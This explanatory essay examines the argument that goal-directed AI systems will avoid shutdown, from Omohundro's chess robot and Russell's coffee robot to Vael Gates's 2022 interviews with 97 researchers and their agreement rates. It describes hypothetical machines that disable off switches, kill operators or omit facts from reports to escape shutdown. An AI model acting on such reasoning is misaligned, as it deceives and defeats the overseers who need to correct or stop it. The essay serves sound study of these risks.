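# How AI researchers respond in interviews to the argument that AI systems will avoid being shut down

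## The argument that a machine with a goal will avoid being switched off

The shutdown argument comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. The argument is that a capable system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) made the case with a chess-playing robot. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated it more generally and more cautiously in *The Superintelligent Will*. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Stuart Russell (2017) used the now-familiar example of a robot sent to fetch coffee.

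The argument has met resistance from the start. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that he had expected his first audiences to agree and start designing safe systems, but some listeners stood up and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence. In February and March 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and asked each of them, among other things, whether a highly intelligent system would have an incentive to avoid being switched off. The meaning of a yes or no answer depends on the steps in the argument.

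### The coffee argument, step by step

Someone gives a robot a single instruction: fetch the coffee. The rest follows in five steps.

1. The robot has a goal, and the coffee is all that counts in it. It picks whichever actions make the coffee likeliest to arrive.
2. It can foresee a shutdown. Its model of the world includes the switch on its back and the people who might press it.
3. A shutdown lowers its chance of success, since a robot that is off fetches nothing.
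4. It can do something about this, at a price smaller than the loss it avoids.
5. So it has a reason to do that thing, for instance to disable the switch.

The robot has a "reason" to disable its off switch only in the sense that, by the robot's own measure, doing so scores higher than leaving the switch alone. The argument doesn't assume fear, consciousness or a will to live. Staying on is an instrumental subgoal, which the robot pursues only because it helps with the coffee. Bostrom compares such subgoals to filing a tax return, which most people do but nobody would call a drive. He argues that an agent whose designers gave it no concern for its own survival would still often care about survival to some degree, as a means to its goals.

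Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. The robot estimates a 0.2 chance that someone will switch it off before it delivers. Disabling the switch takes a little time and lowers the chance of success by 0.01.

- Leaving the switch alone yields (1 − 0.2) × 1 = 0.80.
- Disabling it yields (1 − 0.01) × 1 = 0.99.

The gap of 0.19 is the robot's incentive to disable the switch. More generally, if the coffee is worth V, the chance of shutdown is p, and disabling the switch loses a fraction c of the coffee's value, then disabling it is the better option whenever V(1 − c) > V(1 − p), which reduces to p > c. Because V cancels, a robot on a trivial errand ranks the two options in the same order as a robot curing a disease. This is why proponents can claim that the argument covers almost any goal.

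The same formula also shows that the result can be fragile. With a shutdown chance of 0.02, the gap shrinks to 0.01. A strict maximizer would still disable the switch, but almost any drawback that the example leaves out would reverse the ranking. One such drawback is the risk of getting caught. Suppose people notice the tampering with probability q and immediately switch the robot off. Disabling the switch then yields 0.99 × (1 − q), which is more than 0.80 only if q is below about 0.19.

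### Which step a reply removes

Most replies to the argument deny one step and leave the others standing. The table pairs each premise with a reply that removes it.

| Premise | A reply that denies it | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has a goal | "It's just a program that turns inputs into outputs" | There is no score, so 0.80 and 0.99 describe nothing |
| Only the coffee counts | "We would penalize tampering" | With a penalty of 0.3, disabling yields 0.69 |
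| It foresees a shutdown | "It wouldn't know it had a switch" | Its own estimate of shutdown is 0, so leaving the switch alone looks like 1 |
| Shutdown lowers success | "Another copy would finish the job" | If the copy is sure to deliver, leaving the switch alone yields 1 |
| It can act at a worthwhile price | "It can't reach the switch", or "we would catch it" | The 0.99 option disappears, or falls to about 0.50 if people catch half of all attempts |

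The argument depends most on its first premise, and Omohundro worked hardest on it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture he gave in Memphis in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He then appealed to a theorem from economics, under which an agent can be exploited if it does not act as if it were maximizing expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and pay for the petrol each time. He argued that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would find and fix such inconsistencies, and so would gradually come to behave more like a rational economic agent.

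The theorem describes the losses that can follow from inconsistent preferences, but it does not establish that a given program has preferences about the future of the world. A researcher who doubts that it does has not accepted the argument's first step, so there is no point in pressing the later steps on them. The shouted objection about economics was rude, but it is an example of this doubt.

Omohundro also lists the objections that the idea was anthropomorphic, or that it held only for emotional systems or products of evolution. None of the argument's premises involves emotion or evolution, so these objections, as stated, don't refute any of them. In a set of lecture slides, Russell answered the similar suggestion that we shouldn't put "human" goals like self-preservation into the machine. He replied that death isn't bad in itself, only an obstacle to fetching coffee. "Anthropomorphic"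 can also express a stronger objection, that the concept of a goal comes from human psychology and fits software badly. That objection denies the first premise and deserves an answer. An interviewer would have to ask a follow-up question to find out which objection a speaker means.

The most popular reply is that people can always pull the plug. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a text on Omohundro's website, describes it as the standard reassurance that roboticists give to nervous onlookers. If the reply means that the robot could do nothing about its switch, it removes the argument's fourth step. But if it means only that people are ready to press the switch, their readiness gives the robot more reason to disable it. For example, if the robot puts the chance of shutdown at 0.5 instead of 0.2, leaving the switch alone yields 0.50, and the incentive to disable it grows from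 0.19 to 0.49.

### From the chess robot to the coffee robot

The off switch was first discussed as a safeguard. Russell quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 imagined keeping machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, was less sure this would work when he wrote in 1960 of machines "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere". Neither remark explains why a machine would try to stop people from switching it off.

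Omohundro's 2008 paper opens with the question of what harm a chess-playing robot could do. He answers that without special precautions it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. In the Memphis talk, the explanation is that a robot that is off plays no more chess, so by its own values any action that lets people turn it off scores very low. In the 2013 text, the example goes further, because a simple chess goal gives no negative weight to murder. A robot that expects the roboticist to keep trying to turn it off therefore has a motive to kill the roboticist.

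Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", and Bostrom quotes his definition of them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro conceded that they do not hold for what he called perverse goals, such as turning oneself off, but he thought such goals irrelevant to most real systems.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower resists. He proposed instead the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some subgoals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Self-preservation is the first subgoal on his list, but it requires that the agent's final goal extend some way into the future and that the agent recognize that survival helps, which Bostrom expects to become likelier as intelligence rises. Software that can make exact copies of itself may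 have little use for the survival of any particular copy. It still has reason to protect its goal, since a surviving system with a different goal no longer works towards the old one. An operator can therefore threaten a system's goal by retraining it, without turning it off.

It is still debatable how wide a range of goals the argument covers. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis for an agent with random basic desires. He found some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards keeping one's desires as they are. Such biases are much weaker than a drive in nearly every system, so a researcher can accept the logic of the coffee robot while doubting that it generalizes.

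Russell made the argument publicly in late 2014, in the comments on *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), an essay on the website Edge. Lanier had called the fear of AI a religious story told about ordinary algorithms, and argued that the real danger lies in whatever device does the physical harm, whether or not an algorithm controls it. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (CSER, 2014), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, reports that Russell conceded many of the arguments in circulation were unconvincing and directed readers to the more substantial ones by Omohundro and others. He wrote that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to go on existing, but only because that helps with its assigned task.

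That comment doesn't mention coffee, but the coffee robot was in print by June 2016, when Russell's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* appeared in Scientific American. It describes a robot whose "sole directive" is to fetch coffee, and which disables its off switch or even exterminates anyone who might interfere. Russell wrote that the robot's wish to survive is neither innate nor put there by people, and follows only from the fact that a dead machine achieves nothing. In the 2017 talk he said "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" and told his audience to repeat it three times a day. The undated slides have a clumsier version, "hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead", which may be older. The famous wording therefore dates from 2017 at the latest, but the talk may not have been its first use.

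Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* brought the example to a wider audience. *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, a reader's summary of the book, describes staying switched on as a subgoal implicit in the order to fetch coffee. Other lecture slides by Russell reduce the argument to three lines: the robot must fetch the coffee, it can't do so if it is dead, and therefore it must disable its off switch. This version is easy to remember, but it omits two premises that a working engineer may well want to dispute, that the robot foresees the shutdown and that it can do something about it. Russell himself disputes a different premise, and wants designers to build machines that are uncertain what people want, so that they treat a press of the switch as useful information.

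### Incentive, action and danger

People who say they agree with the shutdown argument may mean that the system has an incentive to avoid being shut down, that it will act on that incentive, or that this is dangerous.

The incentive is the 0.19 difference between the two options under the stated goal. A researcher can accept that it exists without accepting much else. People often don't act on their incentives, and the system would act on this one only if it also noticed the difference, got its estimates roughly right and had nothing in its design or training that outweighed the incentive.

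A machine must do more than want to stay on and try to resist shutdown before it is dangerous. HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, has the incentive and acts on it, but, as Russell points out, Dave still outwits him and switches him off. A machine that resists incompetently might even be useful as a warning. Russell's own case for danger combines the argument about shutdown with a separate worry that people will give machines objectives that leave out things they care about, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. People seldom need to switch off a machine that has the right objective, but when the objective is wrong, switching the machine off is the remedy, and the machine has a reason to prevent that.

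So a researcher can consistently accept that the incentive exists, expect some systems to act on it and still see no great danger, perhaps because people would still manage to switch the machine off. Another researcher might deny that a language model has goals at all, yet expect it to resist shutdown occasionally because it imitates the many fictional machines in its training text. Such resistance could do damage even without the incentive.

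### What an interview can show

A survey that offers only "agree" and "disagree" doesn't show why people disagree. It groups together people who think software has no goals, people who think the guards would win, and people who took the question to be about killer robots with feelings.

Gates used semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer works from a fixed list of questions but decides when to follow up and what to leave out. The interviewer can ask why a researcher holds a view, which can show which premise they reject or whether they have understood the argument as intended. The interviewer can also answer an objection and record the researcher's response to that answer as well as their first reaction.

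To count how often an idea comes up in such transcripts, an analyst labels passages with tags. The same tag can cover passages that share almost no words, such as "someone would notice long before that" and "there are people watching these things." The analyst has to judge which passages belong together, and another analyst might group them differently. One interview can also have several tags, including contradictory ones when the speaker raises an objection and later drops it.

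The flexibility of the interviews makes percentages harder to interpret. If the interviewer skips a question for lack of time, that person drops out of the count. If twenty people bring up the off switch unprompted, nobody knows how many of the others would have agreed had the interviewer mentioned it. Someone who says yes after five minutes of friendly explanation may be partly persuaded by the explanation and partly being polite, and nobody can separate the two from the transcript without a comparison group that heard a different explanation, or none. The interviews record what researchers think of the argument, but they can't show that it is true.

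In Gates's study, the tag "valid" means that a researcher agreed with the argument at some point in the interview, not that the argument is logically valid. The tag still applies to a researcher who accepted the argument briefly and then changed their mind.

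## What researchers said about it before 2022

In 2019, more than two years before Gates's interviews, several well-known researchers argued about the coffee robot in the comments on a Facebook post. A few other interviews from around that time discuss the argument more briefly. Many of the replies that Gates later heard had already appeared in these earlier discussions.

### The Facebook exchange of 2019

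The post was by Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and it linked to *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), an article he had written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people fear a machine takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, and they blamed this confusion on our evolutionary history. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and among our primate ancestors intelligence also helped with social dominance. Zador and LeCun reasoned that AI systems never needed a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

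That answers the claim that a clever machine will want to live because clever animals do. But as a commenter named Elliot Olds pointed out, the shutdown argument starts from the article's own premise that the machine serves the goal it was given. He wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because a shutdown would interfere with making money, "unless we do something special to counteract this". He said he had never seen LeCun address the point.

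Russell then put the coffee robot into a toy mathematical model. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a reader's copy of the thread, preserves his wording. The model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent collects rewards by choosing actions that move it from one state to another. The only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A "human" in the model has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting coffee includes pressing the button. Russell called the result "a simple mathematical observation".

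He was right about that model, but "however small" is true only because the agent loses nothing by pressing the button. That loss is c in the formula p > c, and since it is zero, any chance of shutdown is enough. Most of the thread is about whether anyone would build a robot that the model applies to.

The deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio asked LeCun what he made of Russell's point. The two had clashed before. According to a Vanity Fair article that LeCun quoted in the thread, he had told the BBC that nobody would build human drives such as hunger or self-preservation into robots, and Russell had called his position on self-preservation "simply and mathematically false". LeCun now said that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people smart enough to build superintelligent machines were stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with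 no safeguards". He offered five replies:

- The robot's interest in survival disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and people can turn it off then.
- Only very stupid designers would leave safeguard terms out of the objective of such a powerful machine.
- Competent designers would also keep a way to add new terms when something unforeseen went wrong, much as education and laws do for people.
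- Even a superintelligent machine is open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
- A second machine, built only to neutralize the first, would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialized machines beat general ones.

The reply about delivery works for a single cup of coffee, but only once it has arrived. It doesn't help with Olds's stock trader, whose job never ends. The replies about physical attack and a guardian machine are reasons to think the robot would lose, but they don't change its incentive. LeCun's case therefore rests mainly on safeguards and on objectives that people can change. He compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people but nobody would be stupid enough to build. Gates heard versions of this reply in 2022.

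Russell answered that leaving out emotions doesn't help, because the behavior doesn't depend on them. He thought designers already leave out safeguards. When Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build machines that aren't aligned with our values, he replied, "That's what we are doing, all the time." His examples included social media feeds that maximize clicks and fossil fuel companies that maximize profit. Richard Mallah, another commenter, added that there are too many caveats to write them all into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe.

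LeCun objected that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his own point, since Facebook wouldn't have needed to change the objective unless it had given the wrong one to a system that reaches billions of people. LeCun thought this unremarkable, because people had seen the bad side effects and corrected them. I think both readings are fair, but we can't learn much about shutdown from either.

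 The software that ranked Facebook's posts couldn't foresee the correction and act to prevent it, which is what the coffee robot does.

Bengio worried that future systems might be intelligent enough to foil attempts to set their objectives. LeCun replied that equally powerful AI systems could set those objectives, and compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a neural network trained to judge another network's output. Bengio answered that such learned judges tend to be biased, and that much more research was needed. LeCun eventually narrowed the disagreement by suggesting that everyone accepted that no one can predict all the effects of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update it. The remaining dispute was over the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with an objective people couldn't change.

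Zador attacked a different part of the model, questioning whether switching off the human was the optimal solution. He argued that unless the robot is omnipotent, killing people is risky, because they may retaliate or build "protector robots" at least as well armed. If it is omnipotent, it has endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. In effect, Zador was saying that c is large. This is a good objection to the claim that the robot would kill, but a much weaker one to the claim that it would avoid being switched off, since the force field is also a way of avoiding that. Russell made the same point and added that the solution was optimal by construction within his model. Zador replied that it was like solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural answer.

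LeCun made two more points that don't depend on designers being careful. One was that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired objectives, since otherwise non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. But the orangutan example shows at most that intelligence doesn't always lead to domination. It can't show how strongly an animal would avoid death purely as a means to something else, because evolution has already given orangutans a survival instinct. And for a strict maximizer, a subgoal's weight comes entirely from the main goal.

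The other point was that essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to optimize an objective, and it then carried out its task "with no regards to the objective". This contradicts the argument's first premise, at least for the systems of 2019. Russell had already answered that the worry was about what would happen if people kept building systems around fixed objectives and made them more capable. LeCun thought they were "arguing about the sex of angels", because no one had even the beginnings of a design for such machines.

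Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the misalignment of values, while Russell was not willing to take that risk with human existence. This is a disagreement about acceptable risk, which people can have even if they agree about whether a robot told to fetch coffee would resist being shut down.

### Four optimists

The same year, the research group AI Impacts interviewed four people who were relatively hopeful about advanced AI: Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI; Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, PhD students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's center at Berkeley; and Robin Hanson, an economist. The interviewers wanted to know whether reducing the risks of advanced AI was worth significant effort, so the four didn't have to take a position on whether AI systems would avoid being shut down. Shah summarized the conversations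 in his Alignment Newsletter and described all four as "relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk".

Shah said the most about instrumental subgoals. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he said that the classic arguments describe a machine with two separable parts, an objective and an intelligence that can serve any objective. He doubted that future systems would divide so neatly. Training by reward gives a system many rules of thumb that tended to earn reward in the past, which it then follows without working out what would earn the most. He still expected advanced systems to do some planning, but with a jumble of motives like a person's.

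Shah used humans as his evidence, saying that they "kind of sort of pursued convergent instrumental sub-goals, but not really". Others can persuade them to adopt different goals, and they change goals fairly often. This is clearer evidence about whether intelligent beings protect their goals than about whether they protect their lives. Most people do try to stay alive, but evolution may explain that without the shutdown argument. Shah said that the comparison mostly lowered his confidence in the existing arguments and gave him no argument for safety. He agreed when one of the interviewers, Sara Haxhia, objected that a human with a lot of power could be dangerous without maximizing anything.

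Elsewhere in the conversation, Shah used reasoning close to the shutdown argument. He thought an AI system would almost certainly have to deceive people to cause human extinction, because they would turn it off if it didn't plan for their interference. But he would be very surprised if nobody had noticed such deception earlier, in a system too weak to do as much harm. This is a more careful version of the reply that humans would monitor AI systems, which came up again in 2022. It holds only if progress is gradual enough for early failures to happen and for researchers to fix their causes. Shah estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people concerned about the long-term future. If a system went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70%, though he had little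 confidence in that number.

Gleave didn't discuss shutdown directly in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), but he objected to the inference that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would kill everyone. He said such a system would have to outsmart all of humanity working against it, not just one person. It would start without property or legal protection, and its opponents would know a lot about how it worked. This objection is about whether the system would win and doesn't address whether it would try to avoid being shut down. Gleave also disliked long chains of reasoning with little evidence behind them, and wanted proofs or experiments. He admitted that this might be unfair, since some of the problems would appear only in very advanced systems.

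Christiano's doubts were more general. Bergal (2019) reported in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* that Christiano saw no good evidence yet for confident pessimism. According to Shah's summary, Christiano took seriously the worry that a hostile system might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. But he saw many places where the argument for disaster could fail, and one such failure would be enough to avoid disaster. He expected to change his mind if a system turned on people after pretending to behave well, without causing a catastrophe.

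Hanson compared the problem to that of an employer whose agent has interests of its own. He thought the economic literature showed that the employer's losses tend to be bounded, even when the agent is smarter. Shah found it "crazy" to extend this to perfectly rational agents, and said that he and others had looked for papers supporting it and found few. Hanson also expected human-level AI to take centuries, and thought that about a hundred people working on the problem would be enough for now. These points give someone who accepts the coffee argument a reason not to worry about it yet, but they don't answer it.

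### Why these conversations can't show how common a view was

Christopher Nathan and Keith Hyams of the University of Warwick interviewed fifteen researchers, about half of them in AI and the rest in biotechnology. Their paper, *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (2022), reports no question about shutdown, and misaligned AI came up only in passing. One interviewee was directly concerned about misaligned AI. Another, a senior AI researcher, said that only a "small minority" took the arguments for studying it seriously. That was one person's impression of the field, and Nathan and Hyams said they weren't aiming for a statistically representative sample.

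The other conversations are no better for estimating how many researchers held each view. LeCun and Russell were defending positions they had already taken in public, and the other commenters had chosen to join in. AI Impacts picked its four interviewees because they were optimistic, so it isn't surprising that all four found the traditional arguments weak. Even if it had picked four researchers at random from an evenly divided field, all four would have been skeptics about one time in sixteen. Three of the four also worked on AI safety and knew the arguments well, which was unusual among AI researchers.

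An "optimist" could still think AI was likely to be dangerous. Gleave, for example, put the chance that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm without a dedicated safety effort at 60 to 70%. A 2016 survey of published AI researchers reached hundreds of people but used only fixed questions.

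## The 2022 interviews: 97 researchers and how many agreed

Vael Gates put the shutdown argument to researchers, most of whom didn't know it in any detail. Of the 91 who answered the question, 55 (60%) agreed with the argument at some point in the interview. At least 15 of those 55 also disagreed with it at some point, so at most 40 (44%) agreed throughout.

### Who took part

Gates was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and had finished a doctorate in neuroscience at Berkeley the year before, according to the Stanford FSI page *Vael Gates*. According to the project's page, *Interviews*, 92 of the 97 researchers were selected at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, in 2021. The other five came from recommendations.

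In a Stanford talk on early results, Gates (2022) described the conference group as people with accepted papers. That is a slightly different group from people who submitted papers, because both conferences reject most submissions, and researchers whose papers are accepted are likely to be more accomplished. Also, only the invitations were random. Gates emailed researchers who weren't expecting it, and each decided whether to reply.

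Gates held 86 of the 97 interviews between February 2 and March 4 as an academic study under ethics review. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022), six of the other eleven were with conference authors and five were with people Gates thought "particularly useful to talk to" about safety, most of them senior researchers at specific organizations. Those five had thought about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, far more than the others. But even if all five agreed with the shutdown argument, leaving them out would only lower the share who agreed from 60% to 58%.

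Gates didn't mention risks from advanced AI in the first email, to avoid a biased sample, since people who already worry about AI would be more likely to accept an invitation to talk about its dangers. The interviews took place on Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates paid the participants, at least in the batch of eleven.

Eighty-seven of the 97 were men (90%). The median age was about 30, which the team estimated from the year of each person's first degree. Sixty-six people worked in academia (68%), 21 in industry, seven in both and three at research institutes. PhD students were the largest group, with 38, and only three people were full professors. Fifty-seven people worked in the United States and four in China, although 11 had taken their first degree in China. The results therefore reflect the views of the young researchers who do much of the daily work in machine learning more than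 those of the people who run the laboratories. None of the earlier conversations about the coffee robot had included many of these younger researchers.

### The CEO and the one-page memo

One of the published transcripts, *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, shows how Gates used the script. The interviewee, code-named cvgig, is a computational neuroscientist, and the conversation lasts 39 minutes.

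Gates starts by asking which area of AI the researcher works in, what excites and worries them most about AI, and what the world will look like in 50 years or more. In some of the earlier interviews, Gates also asked what motivated people in their work, but later dropped the question. In *Interview with David Duvenaud*, from the first day of the study, Gates called this part the "softball section".

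Four minutes in, Gates turns to AGI, a term used loosely in the study for AI that could do every job people do now. Examples include a "CEO AI" and a "scientist AI". To make this easier to imagine, Gates describes ten years of progress, from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, which could write text, translate, and do some programming and mathematics. Gates then asks whether such general systems will ever exist and, if so, when. The neuroscientist thinks they are more than 50 years away and doubts that current methods will lead to them. This part of the conversation takes more than 18 minutes, almost half of the total.

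Gates next raises the question of alignment, and imagines telling a CEO AI to maximize profits without running out of money, exploiting people or causing side effects. Gates says that nobody is currently good at translating such wishes into mathematics that a machine can optimize, and that this may remain a problem. Gates then presents the argument that very capable machines won't pursue exactly what their builders intended, and that this is dangerous. The neuroscientist completely agrees.

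After 27 minutes, Gates reaches the shutdown question by continuing the story of the CEO AI. The AI must get human approval for any big plan, and the humans want a one-page memo. It notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down when the memo contains certain information, so it leaves that information out. Gates stresses that nobody has built self-preservation into this AI. Gates then asks what the researcher thinks of the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to make sure nobody shuts them off or limits them in pursuing their goals, "and this is dangerous".

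Gates quoted Russell's line about coffee in the Stanford talk, but the script uses a CEO AI writing a memo instead of a coffee robot. The memo makes it easier to accept one step of the argument, that the machine has a way to resist shutdown that is worth the effort. A coffee robot has to reach its switch and disable it, whereas a CEO AI already has to leave almost everything it knows out of a one-page memo, so leaving out one more fact takes very little effort. In the formula p > c from the coffee example, c is close to zero, and almost any real chance of shutdown is larger. The memo's readers may also struggle to tell deception from careless summarizing, which makes punishment less likely.

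Someone who agrees with the memo story accepts a milder claim than Russell's conclusion. Human executives also leave awkward facts out of their reports, so a researcher may expect the same of a machine without expecting it to disable its off switch, let alone attack anyone. The question also mentions limits, so a researcher could say yes while thinking of budget controls or retraining rather than shutdown.

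Gates also asked about the incentive and the danger in the same question, so a researcher who accepted the incentive but expected people to cope with it had no simple answer. When Gates put the question to the Stanford audience, one person wrote in the chat that they agreed about the incentive but were "unsure of the danger". Gates thought researchers resisted the question partly because it implied that things might be very dangerous. The wording probably lowered the number who agreed, and some of the researchers counted as disagreeing may accept that the incentive exists. One of the two most common objections was that humans or other AI systems would keep watch, which someone who accepts the incentive could also believe.

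Nobody in the Stanford chat disagreed outright, and most people typed that they agreed. They had chosen to attend and had just listened to Gates make the case for 23 minutes. The researchers in the study had heard a much shorter version, as part of a conversation on a subject they hadn't picked.

The researchers were also judging a hypothetical machine. GPT-3 was the most advanced system in the script, and Gates finished the main batch of interviews before new models such as Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gato came out in April and May 2022. Gates told the Stanford audience that no existing system showed this kind of incentive, and suggested that systems at the time weren't good enough at reasoning or at operating in complex settings. So a researcher who wanted to see evidence before agreeing would have had good reason to hold back. Russia also invaded Ukraine during the interviews, which Gates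 thought might have made some people feel that the world was unstable and worry more about existential risks.

### Turning conversations into counts

The neuroscientist answered the shutdown question in less than 90 seconds, less time than Gates took to ask it. They began "Well, right", and said it depended heavily on the objective function, the quantity that the system optimizes. The neuroscientist found it "pretty ridiculous" that a CEO robot would maximize profit rather than people's happiness, but said that even a better objective could go wrong in many ways, because simple objectives have pathological consequences in large, complex systems. They gave Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as an example, and added that they certainly wouldn't build such a thing. Gates then asked whether the neuroscientist had heard of AI safety.

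An analyst could reasonably tag this answer as agreement, because the speaker accepts that such objectives lead to bad results, or as disagreement, because the speaker thinks a sensible designer would choose a different objective. Either tag is possible even though the speaker never mentions shutdown or the memo in it.

Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang did most of the tagging and Maheen Shermohammed analyzed the results, according to *AI Risk Discussions website*, the post that announced them. Gates helped and made occasional corrections, but didn't check all the tags. The team described the process as somewhat haphazard. The tagging also wasn't blind, so what the taggers knew about a speaker could influence how they read an ambiguous answer. Gates, for example, had conducted the interviews and remembered at least some of the interviewees.

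The usual check is for two people to tag the same transcripts separately and report how often they agree. Without it, nobody knows how many of the 91 answers another reader would have tagged differently. If five answers were retagged from agreement to disagreement, the overall share who agreed would fall by more than five percentage points. Other researchers could run this check on most of the interviews, because 83 of the participants agreed to share anonymized transcripts.

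### How many agreed

Six of the 97 researchers did not answer the shutdown question. In some interviews, Gates never got to it because the discussion of AGI and alignment had taken so long. Gates skipped later questions much more often. For example, only 55 people answered whether they would work on alignment research, partly because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments.

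Of the 91 who answered the shutdown question, 55 said at some point that the argument was valid and 36 never did. The 55 include people who agreed with some hesitation, for instance by saying it seemed like something that might happen.

Fifty-one people said at some point that the argument was invalid. At most 36 of them never agreed with it, so at least 15 are among the 55 who agreed at some point. That leaves at most 40 people who agreed and never disagreed. Of the 95 people who answered the alignment question, 55 agreed at some point and 40 never did. Fifty-eight disagreed at some point, so at least 18 people gave both answers.

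| Who counts as agreeing | Shutdown question | Alignment question |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who agreed at some point | 55 of 91 (60%) | 55 of 95 (58%) |
| Only people who never disagreed | At most 40 of 91 (44%) | At most 37 of 95 (39%) |

The lower figures are maximums because some of the people who never agreed may only have been unsure. For example, if six of the 36 were unsure about the shutdown argument and never called it invalid, then 21 people gave both answers and only 34 of the 91 (37%) agreed throughout.

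The study used the more generous rule. Whether that was right depends on how many of the people who gave both answers ended up agreeing.

The totals don't show which answer people gave first, but Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, checked the order for a few answers about AGI. Nine people said that AGI would never happen but also estimated when it would. Gates checked four of these, and in all four the person said "never" first. If people changed their answers about shutdown in the same direction, most of those who gave both answers ended up agreeing, and the generous rule is closer to the truth. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from only four cases on a different question.

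Gates often argued back, which may well have moved people towards agreement. Gates also had strong views, and told the Stanford audience that there was a very good possibility of people dying early because of AGI. The interviewees didn't necessarily know this. The neuroscientist asked only at the end what the interview was for, and Gates then mentioned being part of the AI alignment community. But in the post about the eleven transcripts, Gates wrote that an interviewer's attitude matters a lot for the outcome, and compared the interviews to therapy, where the relationship affects how open people are, whatever the quality of the arguments. Gates thought it had helped to be noticeably friendly, to know a fair amount about AI and safety, and to have some status.

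A long, friendly discussion gives people many chances to agree, and the study counted anyone who agreed even once. So 60% is best read as the share of researchers whom a sympathetic, well-informed interviewer could get to agree at least momentarily. A questionnaire would probably give a different figure.

The choice of rule changes the share by 16 percentage points, which is more than the ordinary sampling error of about 10 points in either direction for a random sample of 91 people. The six missing answers matter less. The share under the generous rule would have been 63% if all six people had agreed and 57% if none had.

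Gates told the Stanford audience that researchers had been "much less agreeable" about shutdown than about the earlier questions. In the final counts, however, agreement with the shutdown argument was slightly higher than agreement with the alignment argument under both rules, although the differences are too small to mean anything. Gates hadn't finished the analysis at the time of the talk, so the impression may have been wrong. Or researchers may have objected more forcefully to the shutdown argument, which a count of tags wouldn't measure.

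Researchers who agreed with one argument didn't always agree with the other. Of the 68 people in academia who answered both questions, 44% agreed with both arguments. If the answers were unrelated, we would expect about 35%, and in a group this size, chance could easily explain the difference. The lack of a clear link is a little surprising, because Gates asked the questions one after the other and used the same CEO AI in both, which should have encouraged people to answer them alike.

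### Which researchers agreed more often

The team also compared researchers by field. The table uses the fields listed on their websites and Google Scholar profiles, and counts anyone who agreed at any point as agreeing.

| Field | People who answered the shutdown question | Agreed about shutdown | Agreed about alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 9 | 78% | 88% |
| Near-term safety and related areas | 17 | 71% | 82% |
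| Deep learning | 25 | 68% | 65% |
| Computing | 6 | 67% | 33% |
| Reinforcement learning | 19 | 58% | 70% |
| Applications or data analysis | 19 | 58% | 58% |
| Mathematics or theory | 16 | 56% | 44% |
| Computational neuroscience or biology | 9 | 56% | 50% |
| Natural language processing | 11 | 55% | 42% |
| Optimization | 13 | 54% | 62% |
| Computer vision | 19 | 53% | 43% |
| Robotics | 8 | 50% | 62% |

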